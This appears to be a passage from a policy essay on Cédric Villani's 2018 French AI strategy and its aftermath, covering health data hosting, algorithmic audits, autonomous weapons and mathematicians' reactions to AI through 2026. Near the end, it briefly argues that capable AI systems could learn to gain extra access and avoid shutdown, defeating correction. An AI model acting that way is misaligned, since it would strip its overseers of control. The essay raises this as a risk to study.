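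The government accepted the objection in principle but kept delaying the remedy. Olivier Véran, then health minister, promised in 2020 to adopt a new solution within 18 months (Assemblée nationale). The Hub's director later said that a move before 2025 did not seem possible. Officials argued that no French or European provider could meet the Hub's technical and security needs, and a series of market studies supported them. Philippe Latombe, the deputy who chairs the inquiry, doubted that the studies were fair, saying that French companies had apparently not had to answer the same questions as American ones. Vilbœuf could not settle the point at the hearing.

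The state's better defence was that the risk to confidentiality was small. Vilbœuf said the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had judged it very low. The Hub replaces identities with codes twice over, encrypts the data it stores and can refuse Microsoft's engineers any access. In December 2023 the CNIL itself accepted Microsoft as a host for health insurance data. But these safeguards do not reduce dependence on American suppliers. Vilbœuf admitted that if one of them cut off its updates, the security updates would be the first to stop.

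Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told the inquiry about his experience of such a cut-off. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that he lost many digital services overnight and that Google confirmed he could no longer use its products, even privately. His case involves an individual rather than a national platform, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss as theoretical.

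Azure cost about €10.5 million before tax from 2019 to February 2026, and consultants, mostly from Capgemini, cost roughly another €10 million. Delay probably cost more. Chatelain quoted a Cour des comptes finding that the Hub had returned €500,000 against an expected €54 million. Vilbœuf disputed the figure, and it is hard to put a price on a treatment that a study helped avoid. He said about thirty finished projects had already led to advances. He also admitted that access still took too long, and blamed the pandemic, demanding regulation and the quarrel over Microsoft.

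A 2024 law required sovereignty guarantees for sensitive data in the cloud. In July 2025 the government called for tenders, aiming to have a new host running by summer 2026, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*. That plan covered only an interim copy of the main database, and the Hub dropped it in favour of a complete move. Eight providers bid in early 2026. None met all 350 or so requirements, but Ghariani said European services had improved greatly since 2023, especially in managing access and encryption keys. On 23 April the Hub chose Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad (Plateforme des données de santé (2026)). Its offer was among the cheapest. Scaleway did not yet have the SecNumCloud qualification, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*.

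The move is still unfinished in December 2026. The Hub expected to have its own copy of the main database between late 2026 and early 2027, after a security audit and CNIL authorisation. More than 250 projects were running on Azure in April, and Ghariani planned to keep the Azure platform running for another 12 to 18 months. Microsoft will therefore probably host part of the platform well into 2027, about seven years after Véran's promise.

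Ghariani called health data a kind of "last frontier", one of the few areas in which Europeans could still exercise real sovereignty. Villani had said much the same about sector data in 2018. But the stricter rules cover only some health data. Doctolib, which runs France's main medical booking service, keeps data on around 50 million people on Amazon's servers, according to The Connexion's *France moves to cut reliance on Microsoft for health data*. American-owned companies can hold the ordinary certificate for hosting health data, which 302 companies have. Hospitals have also received €75 million of public money for their own data warehouses. In November 2026 the Cour des comptes acknowledged progress but regretted that sovereignty was incomplete (Boero, 2026, *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*).

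### The foreign laboratories in Paris

The research offices that DeepMind, Samsung, Fujitsu and others announced around Macron's speech raised the same question about people. Villani welcomed them, and there is a good case for his view. French scientists could now work for DeepMind without moving to London, and those who stayed in Paris could later join or start a French company. The best evidence is Mistral AI, France's leading developer of language models, whose three founders left the Paris laboratories of DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to create it. Meta's laboratory was older than the speech, so the 2018 announcements deserve only part of the credit.

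One argument against foreign companies' laboratories in Paris is that they make it easier to recruit public researchers, whose loss Villani had warned about. The companies also own the results and decide what to publish. Villani said that French companies with valuable data tended to approach a famous international firm, which offered to advise them and to design and build the system in exchange for the data, although a smaller French supplier could often have done the work better and sometimes for less. A prestigious foreign laboratory nearby would strengthen that habit.

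Mistral's emergence suggests that the gain in talent was real, but the company trains its models on American chips. The laboratories helped keep skilled people in France but did nothing to reduce the country's dependence on foreign hardware and cloud services, which is the more serious problem.

### Villani on Europe, the United States and China

In *Building a Europe of artificial intelligence*, a talk at the Collège de France while he was still a member of parliament, Villani asked why Europe struggled to succeed in a field it had helped to create. America led in development, investment and media coverage, and Europe also trailed Asia in many respects. He thought Europe faced real obstacles and that laziness only partly explained its difficulties. Europe had the raw materials, but its cultural and political divisions held it back in a subject that is itself cultural and political. He asked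 the audience to imagine that Europe's existing strengths had become the basis of a worldwide boom.

The optimism and the call for European unity come from the 2018 report. In 2018, however, Villani put the platforms' control of data first and mentioned Europe's fragmentation mostly in passing. In the summary of the talk, fragmentation is the main obstacle and data does not appear.

By September 2026, Villani was describing AI as a contest between the United States and China. In Off Investigation's *L'IA, champ de bataille entre la Chine et les Etats-Unis* (2026), he said that each had built a vast economic and political system around AI, with phenomenal human and material resources. He said that Chinese companies had to raise productivity by 30% with AI, and that Silicon Valley had adopted an "inhuman" working week of six twelve-hour days. He had already called the two countries a duopoly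 in 2018, when he also complained that Europeans treated Silicon Valley as the only model of innovation. The 2018 report began its explanation of their lead with data, but in 2026 he began with people and equipment.

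## Ethics, human control and AI risk

The fifth part of the Villani team's report dealt with keeping AI within French law and values. It focused on the "everyday" algorithms that already influenced what people read, which jobs they heard about and whether they could borrow. The team cited Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil, two critics of automated decisions, who had argued in 2017 that people are not all equal before these systems. The team gave half a sentence to the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence, calling such concerns "purely speculative considerations".

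This justified dealing with existing harms first, but it did not show that larger harms were impossible. The chapter comes closest to arguing that they were in a remark about weapons, which says that many experts thought a machine that could adapt to any situation as a human does was very unlikely and a long way off.

### Explaining and auditing algorithms

Most of the team's ethical concerns began with the black box problem. If a bank's older software refused a loan because the applicant earned less than a fixed amount, anyone could point to the rule. A neural network that recognises images combines thousands of pixels using hundreds of thousands or even millions of learned numbers, and nobody can trace how it reaches its answer. Simpler methods such as decision trees were easier to explain but generally performed less well. The team thought it unacceptable for people to lose access to credit,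 work, housing or health care through decisions that nobody could justify.

The Villani report asked the state to fund research on explaining AI systems, following a 2016 DARPA programme that had supported 13 projects. French researchers would study models that are easier to understand, better interfaces, and what makes an explanation satisfactory to a person. The "grand challenge" on safe and reliable AI later covered some of these topics, although it served industrial users more than people affected by AI decisions, such as rejected loan applicants.

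The Constitutional Council provided a stronger guarantee in June 2018. It ruled that officials must be able to explain in detail how an algorithm reached a decision about someone, and that they may not rely solely on a system that can rewrite its own rules without their control. The Council was reviewing a data protection bill that the government had introduced in December 2017, so Villani had little or no influence on the ruling.

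The team also wanted a body of certified public experts whose audits would count as evidence in court. Regulators and the Defender of Rights, the official who handles discrimination complaints, could call on them during investigations. The experts would not always need the source code. To test a recruitment website, they could submit a very large number of CVs from invented men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The law could oblige a company to open its system to such tests. Associations and journalists would get help to run their own.

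France did not create this body. The nearest equivalent is PEReN, a small team of data scientists that the government set up in 2020 to help regulators examine digital platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 goes further by requiring the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. But most sellers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act of 2024 may assess their own products.

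France set up its national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in January 2025. It is not a separate legal entity and brings together PEReN, Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory. Among other things, it works on risks to national security from advanced models, and it belongs to an international network of institutes that grew out of the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. INESIA therefore has a different origin from the 2018 proposal and a largely different purpose. Job applicants who suspect a recruitment algorithm of discrimination still have no certified public auditor to turn to.

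Villani's team proposed a discrimination impact assessment that would have made developers consider a system's social effects in advance, as companies already did for privacy. The state would have supplied free software to help smaller firms. The AI Act similarly requires public bodies, banks that score borrowers and some insurers to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. This duty falls on the organisations that use a system, whereas the team's proposal applied to developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

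Collective rights over data were the team's most original idea. Privacy law protects information about identifiable people, but a company or police force can use statistics about a neighbourhood to withhold deliveries or send more patrols there, and no resident can object to that use. The team described this gap well, but its remedy was narrow because it did not help groups harmed by data that is not personal. French associations could already bring a class action over personal data, but only to stop an infringement, and the team wanted victims to receive compensation too. Members of parliament had added this measure to a bill before the report came out, and it became law in June 2018.

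Villani's team proposed teaching ethics to every engineering and computing student. It wanted future developers to recognise questions that the law leaves open, such as whether a recommendation system should show people views they dislike. It did not want courses in obeying the law or in being a good person. Law students would also learn some computing. Such mixed courses remain rare, so the proposal has probably had little effect.

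### Police, courts and weapons

Police forces use predictive software to find places where crime is likely or to identify likely offenders and victims. The team's main cautionary example was COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk.

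Villani's team did not mention the reply from the company behind COMPAS, which said that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. That can be true even if the score's error rates differ by race. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have the same error rates for both groups and also indicate the same chance of reoffending. An audit for discrimination must therefore first choose between measures of fairness, and the team left that choice open.

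Its argument about human judgement holds up better. A judge who releases a prisoner against an algorithm's advice has to defend that choice, but one who follows the advice does not, so a human can remain formally in charge and still stop deciding. The team accepted that software, unlike judges, does not become less lenient as the day goes on. It wanted people to know their rights, a responsible human to be identified in every case, and a debate about whether to keep machines out of some decisions altogether. Since 1978, French law had prohibited court decisions based solely on automated profiles. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned predicting that a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality, but it still allows most place-based prediction.

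On lethal autonomous weapons, the team mostly restated French policy. France had started the international discussion in 2013 and held that humans must remain responsible for lethal force. The team supported rules but opposed giving up advanced weapons pre-emptively, because rivals were developing them. It suggested a scale of autonomy, like the one for driverless cars, that would exclude missile defences, torpedoes and remotely operated systems. It thought the public was mainly concerned about the top of the scale, a weapon as adaptable as a person, which did not yet exist.

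That threshold is too high. A drone that selects and destroys a vehicle without human approval is dangerous even if it can do nothing else, partly because its judgement is poor. The team was more perceptive about proliferation. Civilian companies now develop the components, so anyone with some knowledge of AI could adapt them. The team proposed an observatory to monitor this.

In April 2019 Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021 an ethics committee that she had set up for the armed forces advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but to keep working on partly autonomous ones under human command. This advice is close to the 2018 chapter, but both follow a position that French diplomats had already taken in Geneva, where talks on such weapons have still not produced a treaty.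 The proposed observatory does not seem to have been set up.

### The ethics committee and the international panel

The digital ethics committee is the chapter's clearest success. Villani's team modelled it on the national committee that has advised on medicine and biology since 1983. They proposed that it be independent, choose some of its own subjects, organise public debates and advise the state on choices such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. In 2019 the prime minister asked the existing committee to set up a pilot, which began work that December and published opinions on driverless vehicles, chatbots and medical diagnosis. A decree made the pilot permanent in May 2024. Other bodies had also called for more public reflection on digital ethics, but the government adopted the structure that Villani's team had described, including its purely advisory role.

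The chapter briefly encourages international efforts, including a proposal from Quebec for an agency in Montreal, but the idea of a panel on AI like the UN's climate panel came from Macron. France and Canada worked on the idea from 2018 and launched it in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members including the United States and the EU. The OECD provided its secretariat, and Montreal and Paris each hosted a centre of expertise.

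The Global Partnership on AI did not become an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as Macron had first proposed. It ran projects on subjects such as jobs and data, while the IPCC assesses all the research on climate change and has governments approve a summary. In 2024 the partnership's members merged it with the OECD's own AI work. Two later efforts are closer to the IPCC model: the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit in Britain, and the scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

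### Villani's views from 2018 to 2026

Villani spent part of 2018 presenting France's strategy abroad. In November he visited Hong Kong, where he predicted that people's confused relationship with machines would continue, according to HK01's *Cédric Villani:人類與機器的錯亂關係還會維持*. After ChatGPT appeared, he wrote in CDScope, a magazine of the public investor Caisse des Dépôts, that an intelligent being thinks and draws on its experience and sensations to work through a problem. He argued that ChatGPT did none of this and was a sophisticated mathematical formula that used statistics on a body of texts. He also thought AI would help humans repair the planet if they really wanted to.

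In a 2024 debate with the writer Gaspard Koenig, Villani called global inequality and the ecological crisis more pressing than AI, ActuIA reported. In April 2026, in IRIS's *The central role of the scientist is that of a sentinel* (2026), he described the scientist's central role in public life as that of a sentinel.

Villani gave his fullest recent account of AI in a July 2026 debate with Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, a younger mathematician who works on the subject (Regards' *L'IA rend fou*). He recalled his 2018 "pseudo-definition" of AI as any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought reserved for humans. He now added that it must also attract "buzz", which made AI a political and social object as well as a technical one. He objected to saying that programs think, and said that a program wants nothing, seeks nothing and "remains a formula".

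He accepted that language models had transformed programming. They impressed even very experienced programmers and let weaker ones build things they could not build before. But companies also have to test and debug code and check that it does what they need, and he was not sure the models saved time overall. He recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Competition could also cancel the gains. In cybersecurity, for example, AI helps both attackers and defenders, so both may spend more without gaining an advantage. This is a serious argument about the economy, but it has little bearing on how capable the systems are.

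Villani also feared that people would lose the pleasure of understanding. He said a civilisation that automated even the joy of thinking would be a strange one. Mathematicians were already facing a version of this. That same month, at their world congress in Philadelphia, they discussed what they valued in their work now that AI was producing proofs and had solved a few problems that they had been unable to solve for decades (Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*). On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, called that week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics.

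Three days later Villani and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao posted on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argued that famous problems matter because solving them usually brings new ideas, which mathematicians then spend years simplifying and teaching. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks. If the companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, with little credit to earlier work, the answers may stop leading to understanding, and students may lose the problems they learn from. The medallists saw the same danger for other intellectual professions, and wrote that the outcome would depend largely on the humans who control the technology.

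More than 7,000 people signed within a week, but not everyone agreed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections would "not age well" (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026)). Mathematicians had already accepted computer-assisted proofs, as well as arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He expected communities of mathematicians to interpret AI's output in the same way. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign and explained his decision in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026).

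Villani's tone grew more urgent in the autumn. In early October he described a mathematical revolution without precedent in four centuries (Vernet, 2026, *Cédric Villani salue l'IA*). By 1 November he had warned in a television interview that AI would replace mathematicians, and admitted that mathematicians had been naive about it (Dufeigneux, 2026, *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd'hui Cedric Villani*). In 2018 his team had asked, with judges and police officers in mind, whether machines should be kept out of some areas of human judgement, and that question now applied to his own profession.

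In the same interview, Villani no longer believed that politicians mainly needed better scientific information and now thought courage mattered most, according to Public Sénat's *Cédric Villani, le poète de la mathématique*. Much of the 2018 chapter rested on his earlier belief, since audits, assessments and an advisory committee all supply information to people who may not act on it.

Two other Fields medallists were less gloomy about AI replacing mathematicians. Laurent Lafforgue, a French mathematician who works for the Chinese company Huawei, said in October that mathematicians were irreplaceable because a proof that nobody studies or checks has no meaning (Zhao (赵, 2026), in *菲尔兹奖得主洛朗·拉福格*). He may be right about meaning, but computers can already check many proofs, and a university could decide to pay fewer people to study them. At Harvard in November, Terence Tao, who had signed the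 declaration with Villani, proposed that mathematicians respond by judging one another on how they perform at the blackboard rather than on the number of problems they solve (Lausson (2026), in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »*).

### Intentions, capabilities and extinction

Villani has no known public position on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). The medallists' declaration mentions none of them. There is no report that he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, or the 2025 appeal against a race to superintelligence described in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown* (Davies, 2025). He may have signed one without the press noticing.

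Some of his colleagues have been much more explicit. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) responded to the suspicion that such warnings are company hype. He argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast the systems are improving. His argument makes it much harder to call the concern "purely speculative" than it was in 2018. It is stronger on the speed of progress than on whether people would lose control, because mathematical skill does not settle that question.

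Villani's claim that a program wants nothing is useful in practice because people who speak of what an AI "decided" can forget the company that trained it or the official who relied on it. His 2018 team insisted on a responsible human for the same reason. The claim is also a reason to look for danger in companies and states, which do have aims.

But a program can do harm without wanting to, and COMPAS's errors could keep people in prison. Arguments about losing control of AI don't require a machine with feelings or desires either. Developers train a system to complete tasks, and for many tasks it helps to gain more access or avoid being switched off. A capable system could therefore learn to do both, and describing it as a formula would not make it easier to stop. The absence of desire does not settle whether future systems will be capable enough to defeat human attempts to correct them,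 which is a question of evidence.

Pillaud-Vivien gave a different reply in the July debate. He described "agentic" systems, which launch tasks, change files and operate other software, and expected them to be the next kind of AI to reach the general public. He worried about slow, diffuse changes that might matter more politically: people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking, power concentrating in few hands, and society handing over basic intellectual work. These changes could happen even if Villani is entirely right about machine thought. Villani's own fears for mathematics, where a formula can now do much of the work, are one example.
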